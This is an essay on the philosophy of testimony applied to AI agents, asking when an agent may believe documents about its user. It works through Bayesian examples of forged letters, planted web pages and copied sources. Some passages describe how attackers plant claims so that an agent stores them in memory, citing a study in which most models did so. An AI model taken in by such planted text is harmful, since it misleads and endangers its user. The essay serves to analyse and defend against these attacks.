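If an agent may trust documents by default, that permission can't depend on someone having addressed the agent. The best-known defences of default trust don't rely on the distinction between addressees and overhearers.

The oldest argument for default trust in this section comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in a work of 1764 reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He argues that nature has given people two dispositions that fit together. The *principle of veracity* is a tendency to speak the truth. Even the greatest liars, Reid thinks, speak the truth a hundred times for every lie, because truth comes out by itself, while people lie only for some further end, as they take nasty medicine. The *principle of credulity* is a tendency to believe what others tell us. It has no limits in small children and weakens as they meet with deceit. Reid concludes that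 people don't acquire it by reasoning, because then trust would be weakest in children and grow with experience, and the opposite happens. Without this tendency, he adds, most people could find no reason to believe "the thousandth part" of what they are told.

A tendency to believe what we are told doesn't by itself justify believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* reads Reid as holding that this innate faculty justifies our beliefs because it is reliable. So credulity is a good policy for a hearer only where veracity is common among speakers.

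C. A. J. Coady (1992) argues that no one can establish, without relying on testimony, that people generally tell the truth. To check Alice's statement, someone may need Bill's, and to check Bill's she may need Carly's. Eventually she must either return to Alice, which makes her argument circular, or keep bringing in new people and never finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on testimony presents the argument in this form, along with Coady's more practical argument that checking testimony about history, medicine and biology at first hand would take more time than anyone has. Coady observes that many of us have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood. We know about both anyway, so the demand to check first must be too strong. Some philosophers, including Tomoji Shogenji in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*,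 think the view that we need positive reasons to believe testimony can survive the argument.

An agent is worse placed than a person to break out of Coady's circle, because it can't go to Oslo to see whether Mara lives there. Nearly everything it has to go on is text that someone or something else produced, including Mara's own remark that she lives there. But claims about Mara are unusual in that she knows whether most of them are true, and the agent can usually ask her. Asking would settle the questions about the move to Lisbon and the supplier's invoices. Checking is therefore impossible only if it can't rely on any testimony. If Mara's word counts, the agent can check, but asking her about everything would save her no work.

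Tyler Burge's 1993 paper *Content Preservation* gives the most ambitious version. Under his acceptance principle, which Hinchman quotes, a person may accept as true anything intelligible she comes across that is presented as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge bases this on the nature of reason and understanding, not on a record of how often people are right. Roughly, an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and rational sources are guides to the truth, other things being equal. Graham notes elsewhere that Burge prefers "presented as true" to "asserted" because it is broader. The principle would plausibly cover a sentence in a letter to someone else.

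Hinchman finds it too strong, partly because it gives overhearers the same right as addressees. For agents, a more pressing worry is that intelligible text shows at best that something rational produced it, not that the source wanted the reader to have the truth. Attackers also take care to make their documents intelligible.

Burge also compares taking in another person's words to remembering an earlier step in a proof. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes him as calling both processes "purely preservative", meaning that they keep a claim available without adding to its force. An agent's memory often works differently, because the agent may trust a note that omits its source more than the letter it came from. So even if Burge is right about people, his analogy doesn't apply to a memory that strengthens claims as it stores them.

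### The presumptive right and its defeaters

Defenders of default trust now usually state it as a presumptive right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, put slightly more formally:

H is justified in believing S's statement that p if H has no undefeated defeater for it.

A defeater is anything that indicates a statement is false or unlikely to be true, and it is undefeated if nothing else cancels it. Suppose a letter about the user's allergy gives the wrong date of birth. That is a defeater, because the letter may be about another patient. If the clinic then writes to say it mistyped the date, that cancels the defeater, and the agent may believe the letter.

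The principle permits an agent to believe the letter but doesn't require it to. It also leaves open how strong a reason for doubt must be to defeat that permission. Mara's earlier statement that she lives in Oslo is some reason to doubt that she lives in Lisbon, but she may have moved, and the principle doesn't settle whether her old statement outweighs someone else's new one.

Taken literally, the principle lets a hearer who knows less believe more, because that hearer has fewer defeaters. Suppose the software around a model removes the sender's address from a forged email before the model reads it. The model has lost its best clue to the forgery, so the principle now permits it to believe the email. Hinchman avoids this problem by also counting as defeaters any evidence that the hearer ought to have but lacks through "epistemic sloth". An agent's designers would usually be responsible for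 that sloth.

### The gullibility objection

Elizabeth Fricker's counterexample to a presumptive right to believe what we are told is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. A reader has no reason to doubt or trust the blogger. The presumptive right would allow the reader to believe the post, but Fricker thinks doing so would be irresponsible.

In Jennifer Lackey's counterexample, someone on her way home sees a group of aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English. According to the notebook, hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no idea how often aliens tell the truth, whether the words mean what they would in English, or whether the notebook is a joke. So she has no defeaters, yet it seems foolish to believe the notebook.

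Some defenders of default trust disagree and say that the finder may believe the notebook. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel meant to make this easier to accept. Someone suddenly finds herself in a strange place, looking through what seems to be a window at what seem to be ordinary objects nearby, but it could be a screen showing a magnified image of something far away. If she may believe her eyes without first ruling out a screen, the finder should be able to believe the notebook. But how convincing this is surely depends on how often apparent windows turn out to be screens, and on whether anyone gains by installing the screens.

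A web page with no identifiable author that says Mara is allergic to penicillin is much like the blogger's post. The notebook example shows that a reader can also mistake what kind of text she is reading. "Mara is allergic to penicillin" could be a line in a short story or sample data on a specimen medical form. An agent that stored it as a fact would then be making a mistake whether or not the author was honest.

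Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply to the gullibility objection that default trust can require more than the absence of defeaters (reasons not to believe the speaker). The hearer must also be alert to defeaters, so that she would notice any signs of unreliability and withhold belief. A reader who would have believed anything has no right to believe a blogger, even if the blogger happens to be honest. Fricker had argued that anyone who accepts a presumptive right to believe speakers must reject a duty to monitor them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, once both sides accept this duty, they may be arguing mostly about who can use the label "anti-reductionist".

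Unlike some other defenders of default belief, Adler proposes a default rule that gives hearers no duty to search for objections. He compares the rule to a computer's practice of saving a file to the current drive unless the user chooses another. Defaults save effort, and a hearer who inspected every statement for signs of deceit would lose much of that saving. This argument is stronger for people than for agents, because a second model can inspect every document an agent reads, which takes more computing but none of Mara's attention.

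Another advantage of the alertness condition, for anyone who builds agents, is that it can be tested. It concerns what the hearer would do if there were warning signs, and an experimenter can supply them. Pulipaka and colleagues in effect ran such a test, because text whose only purpose is to get a claim stored is itself a warning sign. Without special defences, most of their models usually stored the claim anyway.

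### Do Reid's conditions hold for an agent?

Reid's argument depends on speakers mostly telling the truth and on hearers having some sense of when not to trust them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists that sense as a third disposition in its summary of this line of thought.

The argument works only if lies are rare among the statements a hearer meets. Most people who write to Mara or about her tell the truth, even when an agent reads their messages. But anyone with her address can write to her inbox, and one person can send a thousand copies of a lie. So most people being honest doesn't guarantee that most messages are, let alone most claims about "the user" on public web pages.

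An agent also gives people new reasons to lie. Reid thinks nobody lies without some temptation, and Adler's examples of statements that hearers can simply accept include the time, the weather and the whereabouts of acquaintances, which people have little motive to lie about. Mara's address used to be similar, but once an agent ships her parcels to whatever address it has stored, a thief can gain by lying about where she lives.

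How alert the agent has to be depends on how many falsehoods it meets. In the earlier notation, p is the share of false claims among those it reads, and f and t are the rates at which it stores false and true ones. To keep the share of falsehoods among stored claims at or below some level e, the agent needs

f/t ≤ [e / (1 − e)] × [(1 − p) / p]

Suppose the aim is that at most 1% of stored claims are false, so e = 0.01.

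| Claims the agent reads | Largest permissible f/t | What this demands |
|---|---|---|
| One falsehood per hundred truths (Reid's figure for the greatest liars) | 1.01 | Nothing; the agent can believe everything |
| One claim in ten false | 0.09 | It must store false claims at less than a tenth of the rate of true ones |
| Half the claims false | 0.01 | It must store false claims at about a hundredth of the rate of true ones |

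People may manage mainly because their situation resembles the first row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence from social psychology that humans aren't very good at telling when a particular statement is false, though other researchers dispute this. If the evidence is right, default trust works for people because most of what they hear is true, and their alertness to falsehood helps less than they think. An agent reading material that anyone can write needs that alertness much more.

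It is hard to see where an agent would get the ability to tell when a document should not be trusted. Reid thought that people have an innate skill for reading one another's dispositions from the face, gestures and tone of voice. A document has none of these. People also learn when to withhold trust. The theory in *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* is that they start with the rule "accept others' assertions" and gradually learn factors that override it, which may differ from person to person. Adler gives the used-car salesman as an example of a speaker whom people learn not to trust by default.

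Part of this learning comes from acting on false statements and failing. Someone who follows bad directions gets lost, and Adler argues that if this happened often, people would become less willing to accept what they are told. An agent usually doesn't learn this way because its user discovers the mistake, as Mara would if the agent sent her parcel to Lisbon. The model will accept false statements just as readily in the next session unless someone retrains it or a note records the mistake. An attacker can also try one text on many copies of the same model, which probably share the same weaknesses.

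Sometimes an agent could manage with little alertness. It could follow a rule against letting a source vouch for itself without any insight into anyone's character. Reid remarks that no sensible person takes a man's own word for his honesty. Microsoft found companies asking AI assistants to remember them as trusted sources, and those companies were hoping that the software would take their word for it.

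### What default trust gets right

An agent that believed only what it had checked would be of little use to Mara. Her inbox contains a message from her dentist moving an appointment to Tuesday, one from a conference organiser naming her hotel, and one from her sister saying that Mara is now an aunt. The agent can't confirm any of these without asking Mara or relying on another document. If it stored only what it had confirmed, it would remember little beyond what she had typed in herself, and she would have to read her own email to find out where she was staying.

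These messages resemble Adler's core cases, in which the writer gives simple information about something they can easily know and has little to gain from lying. Nobody needs to examine each one at length. But the agent shouldn't decide from the wording alone that a message belongs in this group, because an attacker can copy the wording of a dentist's reminder. Whether the reminder is safe to believe depends mostly on the channel it came through, what the agent will do with it, and who stands to gain if it is false.

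Designers can judge some of this better than the model can, because they can find out who is able to write to a channel and sample how often its claims are true. If appointment messages from a clinic's verified account are nearly always right, designers have a reason to let the agent believe them by default, as long as it stays alert for signs of trouble. They have no such reason for a web page that anyone could have written, so the agent can note that a claim appears there without believing it.

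## What reasons could an agent have to trust a document?

A clinic's good record gives designers a reason to trust its next message that doesn't come from the message itself. Under the positive-reasons view, which philosophers call reductionism, trust always requires independent reasons like this one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a hearer may believe a speaker if and only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, those reasons don't ultimately rest on testimony, and she has no undefeated defeater, meaning no unanswered reason to doubt the testimony. Defenders of default trust require only the last condition.

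The ban on reasons that rest on testimony seems hard for an agent to comply with, because it gets nearly everything it knows as text. How hard depends on whether the reasons must show that testimony in general is reliable, or only that a particular speaker is reliable on the matter in question.

### Testimony in general

David Hume held in 1748 that we trust witnesses and historians only because we are "accustomed to find a conformity" between testimony and reality. Shogenji quotes this as the classic statement of the view. In global reductionism, this becomes an inference. For example, if a friend says he has a new puppy, and most of what people say is true, then he probably has one.

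Coady objects that nobody has checked enough testimony at first hand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Van Cleve replies that he has checked a great deal. He has seen the Grand Canyon and the Taj Mahal, and thousands of times he has found the beer in the fridge, or the toilet down the hall, where people told him to look. He argues that the share of his checks that came out right matters, not the share of his beliefs that he has checked. The same is true of any sample, but a sample has to be representative, and the accuracy of statements about the fridge is little evidence for the accuracy of statements about ancient Greece.

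Shogenji has a cleverer answer, which lets unverified testimony take part in its own test. Suppose someone reads that it is snowing in Maine and has been told that southbound trains usually come from there. She then sees a southbound train with snow on its roof. This looks like a check on the weather report, but it seems circular because it relies on what she was told about the trains. Shogenji's solution is to take for granted only that people *made* both statements (call this T), and to treat the general credibility of testimony (C) as a hypothesis. If C is true, snow on the roof (N) is more likely than it would otherwise be:

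P(N | C, T) > P(N | T)

It follows from the probability calculus that seeing the snow makes C more likely:

P(C | N, T) > P(C | T)

She never had to assume that testimony is credible. Anyone who acts on what others say gets small confirmations of this kind all day, mostly without noticing, and Shogenji thinks that together they justify trust in testimony.

This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, but it establishes only how accurate documents are on average. Mara's inbox holds dentist's reminders, newsletters and fraudulent messages, and knowing their average accuracy would not help her agent decide whether to believe any one of them.

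### This speaker, on this matter

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees with Coady that the global project is hopeless, and adds that it is unnecessary. She calls testimony a "rag-bag category" whose accuracy depends on the subject and how well placed the speaker is to know about it. A hearer needs only evidence that this speaker is trustworthy with respect to this utterance. This requires the utterance to be sincere and the speaker to be competent, meaning that if she sincerely asserted p on this occasion, p would be true. Sincerity and competence together entail p, but the hearer's evidence for each can fall short of proof.

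Fricker treats trustworthiness as a fact about the speaker. It has to be more than the truth of "if she says p, then p", because anyone who already knows p knows that much, even about a speaker who is guessing. Trust in the speaker is meant to help the hearer judge the claim, so it can't be derived from the claim itself. Fricker therefore separates the evidence the hearer already has for or against p from the evidence the speaker's word adds. The hearer first settles how far to trust the speaker and then weighs this against the improbability of the claim, so a startling claim doesn't lower the estimate of the speaker that goes into the comparison. In the same way, an agent that reads that Mara has moved to Lisbon can assess how well placed the sender is to know where she lives before it considers the stored note about Oslo.

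Fricker thinks it is better for a hearer to work out why a speaker is saying something now than to judge her by her track record. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects its feeder to go on feeding it until the day the feeder kills it. The chicken relied on the feeder's excellent record without knowing why it was being fed. A person's overall record can also mislead about particular subjects. Someone who gets most things wrong can still be right about what she had for breakfast, and a reliable person may be a poor witness where her feelings are involved.

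None of this requires us to investigate everyone who tells us the time. Fricker lets the hearer assume that a speaker is sincere while watching for signs of insincerity. The hearer may also assume competence on matters about which people are nearly always right, such as familiar objects in front of them, very recent events in their own lives, and "one's name, where one works, one's tastes". On other matters the hearer needs to know something specific about the speaker. Shogenji thinks this amounts to default trust, but Fricker's hearer always assesses the speaker and relies on the assumption only when the assessment turns up nothing.

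Most of the items on Fricker's list are facts about the speaker herself. When Mara tells her agent where she lives or what she likes, the agent can assume by default that she knows. When a document contains somebody else's report of Mara's tastes, the agent needs a reason to think that the writer knows them.

### Children, strangers and liars

Small children believe their parents without having the experience to judge them reliable, and it seems harsh to call those beliefs unjustified. Van Cleve accepts that they are unjustified, except in a practical sense. Shogenji thinks children have more evidence than they appear to. A child learns that the French word "amer" means bitter by noticing that people use it when they taste things she finds bitter too. Those same observations give her evidence that these people speak truly, so she has grounds for trusting testimony by the time she can understand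 it.

Even if this reply works for children, it is hard to extend to a language model, which learns words largely from other text. A model can use "bitter" correctly without ever having compared the word with a taste. So its command of English is not evidence that it has checked whether the people who write English tell the truth.

A second objection is that a visitor to a strange city who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe him, even though she knows nothing about him. Gelfert (2019), in *Beyond the 'Null Setting'*, calls this the standard case in a debate that relies on highly stylised examples. Real visitors know more than the example allows. Adler, in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, points out that the visitor will quickly recognise whether the man is local, and Shogenji adds that she has experience of other strangers.

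The most damaging objection to Fricker is empirical. In her account, hearers detect insincerity from the speaker's manner and tone of voice, but Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, collects evidence that people are bad at this. In typical experiments, half the statements are lies, and people sort them correctly 54% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They often look for signs such as fidgeting and averted eyes, which don't appear to be related to lying.

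What matters for belief is how often a speaker is honest when the hearer has judged her honest. On the averages Michaelian uses, people judge 77.9% of honest statements to be honest, and 65.1% of the lies as well. If h is the share of statements that are honest, then

P(honest | judged honest) = 0.779h / [0.779h + 0.651(1 − h)]

When half of all statements are honest, judging honesty by watching the speaker is 54% reliable, while believing everyone is 50% reliable. When nine in ten are honest, the figures are about 91.5% and 90%. Michaelian concludes that the two methods are roughly equally reliable, and that the reliability of both depends on how common honesty is.

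Michaelian cites a study by Park and colleagues in which people described lies they had discovered. Information from third parties played a part in about 52% of cases and physical evidence in about 31%. The liar's behaviour played a part in about 11%, and was enough by itself in only about 2%. People discovered fewer than 15% of the lies at the time. The study has serious limitations, as Michaelian notes, and it leaves out lies that nobody discovered. Still, the people in it generally discovered lies by comparing a statement with other evidence, often much later.

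### What an agent can do with a log

An agent can deliberately build a track record for each source. When it stores a claim, it can record who made it, through which channel and on what subject, and later add whether the claim turned out to be right. People can seldom do this because, as Michaelian observes, they rarely have enough confirmed statements from one speaker on one topic. They also tend to remember a claim but forget its source, so they may go on believing the claim after learning that the source was dishonest.

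The circularity objection is much weaker if the agent keeps a log. Fricker counts a check on a speaker as non-circular so long as it doesn't rely on that speaker's own word. If Mara confirms that her appointment moved to Tuesday, the agent can record that the clinic was right without relying on the clinic's word. Some checks require even less trust in anyone, such as when a reference number opens the right booking or a parcel comes back undelivered. Shogenji takes perception and memory for granted in defending human trust, so it seems fair to let an agent do the same with its user's typed words and the results of its own actions, even though these all reach it as text and a sceptic could ask why it should trust its tools.

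A new agent, like the child, has no experience of its own, but its designers can give it records gathered from many users. Shogenji wouldn't count these, because he requires the evidence to be the hearer's own. That restriction makes sense if the question is whether trust in testimony reduces to other sources of knowledge, but it is no reason to build an agent that ignores good data. Pooled records also help the agent judge unfamiliar senders. It may never have heard from a particular hotel, but it can know how often booking confirmations from hotels are right, and whether Mara has written to this address before. Michaelian's figures suggest that seeing a speaker's face would not help an agent much in detecting lies.

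For most individual senders, an agent has to rely on the track record of that kind of source, because one sender rarely supplies enough documents to check. Suppose the agent wants to be 95% confident that a source is wrong less than 1% of the time. It needs 299 checks with no errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A dentist who writes four times a year would take about 75 years to supply that many documents.

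The calculation also assumes that the source's error rate stays the same, but an attacker has no reason to keep it constant. Someone who runs a newsletter can send 299 accurate issues and put the false claim in the next one, and a thief who takes over the clinic's account immediately benefits from the clinic's record. An agent that relies only on the record is like Russell's chicken, which expected to be fed on the day it was killed. The agent does better if it also considers what the sender would gain and keeps separate records for each subject, so that accurate appointment reminders don't lead it to trust the clinic about whose invoices Mara wants paid.

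### Hybrid views

An agent can have good reasons to trust a source that is unreliable. *Dualism in the Epistemology of Testimony and the Ability Intuition* (Palermos, 2011) retells an example from Jennifer Lackey. Max has known Ethel for ten years and has excellent grounds for trusting her. During a personal crisis that nobody knows about, she tells him that someone has stolen her purse, though she has no reason to think so. By coincidence, she is right. Max's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't know that the purse has been stolen, because Ethel was not a reliable source on this occasion.

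Lackey's alien notebook, discussed earlier, is meant to show the opposite failure, in which the source is reliable but the reader has no reason to think so. She therefore requires that the statement be reliable and that the hearer respond properly to warning signs, have no undefeated defeaters, and have some positive reasons to believe it. The surroundings must also be suitable. In another of her cases, a visitor asks for directions in a city where all but one person always deceive outsiders. He happens to ask the honest one, so he gets the right directions only by luck.

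Because the source supplies part of the justification, the hearer's reasons can be weaker than reductionists require. They need only make it "rational, or at least, not irrational" to accept the statement. Lackey thinks ordinary people get such reasons from general experience of contexts, types of report and types of speaker. Someone who has never met an astronomer can still trust an astronomy lecture more than an astrology lecture. People believe a stranger more readily when he says what he had for breakfast than when he reports a UFO, and they prefer a local's directions to a tourist's.

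Other philosophers have resisted the compromise. Perrine, in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that Lackey's counterexample to default trust fails. Faulkner (2009), in *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*, objects that her view is a sophisticated form of reductionism. His own hybrid view, by contrast, holds that testimony passes on knowledge that someone already has. A reductionist can agree that a hearer's reasons must connect her with reliable testimony. On such a view, we infer things from testimony much as we infer the temperature from a thermometer.

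An agent can treat a document like a thermometer, trusting it to the extent that it is reliable. This works for the airline's computer, which can't promise anyone anything, as well as for the doctor. The useful part of Lackey's analysis is her list of what can go wrong: the source can be unreliable, the surroundings can be hostile, and the reader can lack any reason to think that the source is reliable or the surroundings are safe. An agent can't see directly whether a source is reliable or whether someone has tampered with it, so it has to estimate both.

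### Putting a number on a reason

Bayes' rule says how much an estimate of this kind should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding this statement in the document if the claim is true, divided by the chance of finding it there if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. The first factor covers the earlier evidence and the second covers what the document adds, which keeps Fricker's two strands separate. A document then gives a "positive reason" to believe a claim exactly to the extent that its ratio exceeds 1.

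Three quantities determine the ratio. Let a be the chance that an honest document of this kind states the claim if it is true, and b the chance that it does so if the claim is false. "Honest" here means only that no attacker controls the document, so an honest document can contain mistakes. Let e be the chance that an attacker does control it and states the claim regardless of the truth. If the claim is true, the statement appears either because the document is honest and reports it, with probability (1 − e)a, or because the attacker put it there, with probability e. The same reasoning with b covers the case where the claim is false. So

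likelihood ratio = [(1 − e)a + e] / [(1 − e)b + e]

Claim A is that Mara is allergic to penicillin. Suppose the agent gives it a probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, before reading anything. This number and those that follow are illustrative.

If Mara had this allergy, a letter from her doctor about her drug allergies would very probably mention it (a = 0.9). The letter would seldom mention it by mistake (b = 0.005), and forged letters of this kind are rare (e = 0.001). The ratio is 0.9001 / 0.005995, or about 150, which raises the odds to roughly 16.7 to 1 and the probability to 0.94.

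A web page unrelated to her medical care is very unlikely to mention an allergy even if she has one (a = 0.01), and far less likely to if she doesn't (b = 0.0001). If an attacker controls one such page in a hundred (e = 0.01), the ratio is 0.0199 / 0.010099, or about 2, and the probability that she has the allergy rises only to 0.18.

The web's higher rate of attack explains only part of the difference. In the next table, e varies while a and b stay fixed for each document.

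| Chance that an attacker controls the document (e) | Doctor's letter: ratio | Doctor's letter: probability of claim A | Web page: ratio | Web page: probability of claim A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.92 |
| 0.0001 | 176 | 0.95 | 50 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 150 | 0.94 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 0.87 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 0.49 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

Without attackers, the web page would be almost as good evidence as the letter, because the few pages that mention Mara's allergies would mostly be right. At an attack rate of one in a hundred, the letter still brings the agent's confidence to 0.87, while the page provides almost no evidence.

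Honest web pages rarely state that Mara is allergic to penicillin, while planted ones always do. So although attackers control only one page in a hundred, they control about 90% of the pages that make this claim. Among letters that make it, about 1% are forged, assuming a rate of one forgery per thousand letters overall. An agent therefore needs to know how common attacks are among pages that make claims about its user, rather than among web pages in general.

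Greater accuracy on the part of honest authors can't repair this. If honest pages never made a false claim about Mara, b would be zero and the ratio would be

1 + (1 − e)a / e

For the web page, the value is 1.99, barely more than before. The statement gives little support unless a is well above e, meaning that an honest document is much more likely to mention the fact than an attacker is to be in control. A document with no ordinary reason to mention the user is therefore weak evidence about her, even when attackers are rare.

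Before storing a claim, an agent can roughly test whether it has such a reason to trust the document by asking whether the claim's absence would have been surprising. If the doctor's allergy letter didn't mention penicillin, the probability of claim A would fall from 0.10 to about 0.01, because a letter like that ought to have mentioned it. Its absence from the web page wouldn't change the probability.

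Designers can estimate a and b for common types of document by sampling them, and Owen, Sobel and Goldman, among others, have already given Bayesian accounts of a hearer's reasons. Estimating e is harder. To be 95% confident that fewer than one letter in a thousand is forged, designers would have to check nearly 3,000 letters without finding a forgery, and the rate can change as soon as forging becomes profitable. It also varies with the claim, even between sentences in the same inbox. Few people gain by inventing a penicillin allergy for Mara, but a supplier might well gain from claim C, that she wants its invoices paid without asking her.

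### Confident wording

The page about Mara might be written with great assurance. It might state that she has a "confirmed, severe" allergy, cite her records and use correct medical terms. Readers usually find this convincing, and the formula shows when they should. Let h be the chance that an honest document which states the claim would be worded this way, and k the chance that a planted one would be. Suppose for simplicity that honest authors are just as confident when they are mistaken, as a doctor who had mixed up two patients would be. The ratio becomes

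[(1 − e)ah + ek] / [(1 − e)bh + ek]

If attackers write confidently as often as honest authors do, h and k are equal and cancel out, so the wording makes no difference. But attackers can easily use any wording, and will choose whatever persuades. If half of honest pages and all planted ones are this confident, the ratio for the web page falls from 2.0 to 1.5, so the confidence counts slightly against the claim. The same applies to a professional layout or a statement that the information comes from a trusted source.

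Michaelian's figures suggest that a speaker's manner is weak evidence of honesty, even face to face. When a speaker seems honest, the odds that she is honest rise by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.779 / 0.651). A document's manner is probably weaker evidence still, because someone who plants a document can revise it until it works, whereas a human liar has to control voice and face in real time.

Features that an attacker can't easily copy are much stronger evidence. Suppose that one letter in a hundred is forged, which gives a ratio of 60, and that this letter carries a patient number known only to Mara and the clinic. If 90% of genuine letters carry the right number and only 1% of forgeries do, the ratio rises to about 176, close to what it would be if nobody forged letters. If the number leaks and every forger includes it, the ratio falls to about 56.

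## When do several documents that agree count as confirmation?

Claim A, that Mara is allergic to penicillin, appears in her doctor's letter and on a web page unrelated to her medical care. With the earlier illustrative numbers, the letter alone raises the probability of the allergy from 0.10 to 0.94, and the page has a likelihood ratio of about 2. If the page's author learned of the allergy without relying on the letter, the agent can multiply the letter's likelihood ratio by the page's, which raises the probability to 0.97. If the author copied the letter, the probability stays at 0.94.

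Corroboration is support from a source that doesn't depend on the first one. It makes little difference here because the letter is such strong evidence, but an agent often has only weak sources for a claim. In those cases, it matters a great deal whether the agent has several independent sources or several copies of one.

### Independent witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that unreliable witnesses can make a story very probable if they tell it independently. A false witness could tell so many different stories that two would hardly ever tell the same one by chance. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies this to trials. If one eyewitness tells a strange story that clears the defendant, the witness may seem to have made it up. That explanation is much less plausible once a second, independent eyewitness tells the same story.

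Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, give a simple model of an unreliable source. With probability r, the source is fully reliable. Otherwise it answers at random, and states the claim with probability a whether or not the claim is true. One report then has a likelihood ratio of

[r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

Suppose two people each have a one in ten chance of knowing where Mara lives, and otherwise name one of 100 cities at random. One of them is about 12 times as likely to say Lisbon if she lives there as if she doesn't, and both are about 147 times as likely to say it. For a yes-or-no question that they answer by tossing a coin when they don't know, the ratios are only 1.2 and 1.5. Agreement on something specific is much stronger evidence, as long as mistaken sources would have given different answers. Often they would have given the same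 one. If Mara's employer has an office in Lisbon, two people who guess may both guess Lisbon, and an attacker's documents all name the same city because the attacker chose it.

Olsson (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, sets out the usual definition of independence. Let H be the claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be the statements of it in two documents. The documents are independent if

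P(E₂ | E₁, H) = P(E₂ | H)

P(E₂ | E₁, not H) = P(E₂ | not H)

The definition has to hold the claim's truth or falsity fixed, because any two good sources will tend to agree. Suppose the claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each document states it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Before reading anything, the agent should give the second document a 50% chance of stating the claim. After finding the claim in the first document, it should raise this to 68%, even though there was no copying. The first document makes the claim more likely to be true, and the second is more likely to state the claim if it is true.

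An agent can test whether two documents are independent by supposing that the claim is false and the first document states it anyway, then asking whether this makes the same mistake more likely in the second. If the first document is a doctor's letter saying that the user has an allergy, a mistake in it makes the same mistake more likely in a pharmacy record that someone typed up from the letter, but probably not in a report of a skin test at another clinic.

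When documents are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two with a ratio of 4 give a combined ratio of 16. A report that leaves the probability unchanged has a ratio of 1, so any number of such reports still give 1, and their agreement adds no support. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independent witnesses could establish a story even if no single report had any credibility. Olsson proved in 2002 that they can't, on this definition of independence. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* states the same result for sources that answer at random. Michael Huemer, who made a similar argument in 1997, now thinks the definition doesn't capture the ordinary meaning of independence. Olsson replies that it has been useful across philosophy and computer science, which seems a good reason to keep it here too.

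Bovens and Hartmann later proved, as Olsson did separately, that no score of how well a set of documents fits together can be a general guide to truth, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. An agent therefore can't rely on such a score to avoid asking where the documents came from. In Bovens and Hartmann's proof, one set of three claims is more probable than another when the sources are poor, but less probable when the sources are good. A score based only on the content of the claims must rank the two sets the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

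### When the documents may be copies

An agent seldom knows for certain that its documents are independent. Suppose that each source states the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, as before, but that there is an even chance that all n documents are copies of one source. If they are copies, they all state the claim whenever the original does. The likelihood ratio for n documents that all state it is

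(½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8ⁿ) / (½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2ⁿ)

The table compares this with the case where the documents are certain to be independent. The last column instead assumes a 1% chance that one attacker wrote all the documents and would state the claim whether or not it was true. Otherwise, the documents are independent.

| Documents that agree | Certainly independent | Even chance that all are copies | 1% chance that one attacker wrote them all |
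|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 64 | 6.3 | 29 |
| 4 | 256 | 6.0 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.6 | 32 |
| 10 | about a million | 4.5 | 12 |
| 20 | about a trillion | 4.1 | 2.1 |

With an even chance of copying, three documents are worth about a tenth of what they would be worth if they were certainly independent, and a fourth makes the case slightly weaker. Three independent sources would almost never all state a false claim, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from copying, which more agreement can't reduce. Independent sources also leave out some true claims, so three would all state a true claim 51% of the time, and four only 41% of the time. Each additional document that agrees therefore makes copying more likely. If the claim started with a 50% chance of being true, the probability that the documents are copies rises from 50% to 66% after three documents and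 90% after ten. The ratio falls back towards 4 because the agent is becoming sure that it has just one source.

If an attacker wrote the documents, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, because an attacker who would make the claim whether or not it was true provides no evidence for it. As agreeing documents accumulate, even a small chance that one attacker wrote them all eventually outweighs their agreement.

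Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, used a model of police line-ups to show that unanimous agreement can become weaker evidence as more witnesses are added. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before anyone testifies, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise that probability to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law acquitted defendants in capital cases if the judges unanimously found them guilty.

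A little disagreement can therefore strengthen a case. Suppose three of four documents state the claim and the fourth doesn't. They can't all be copies of one source, so the ratio is 16, compared with 6 when all four agree. This assumes that the documents either all copy one source or are all independent. If the three copy one source and the fourth is independent, the ratio is 1, because one source states the claim and an equally good source omits it.

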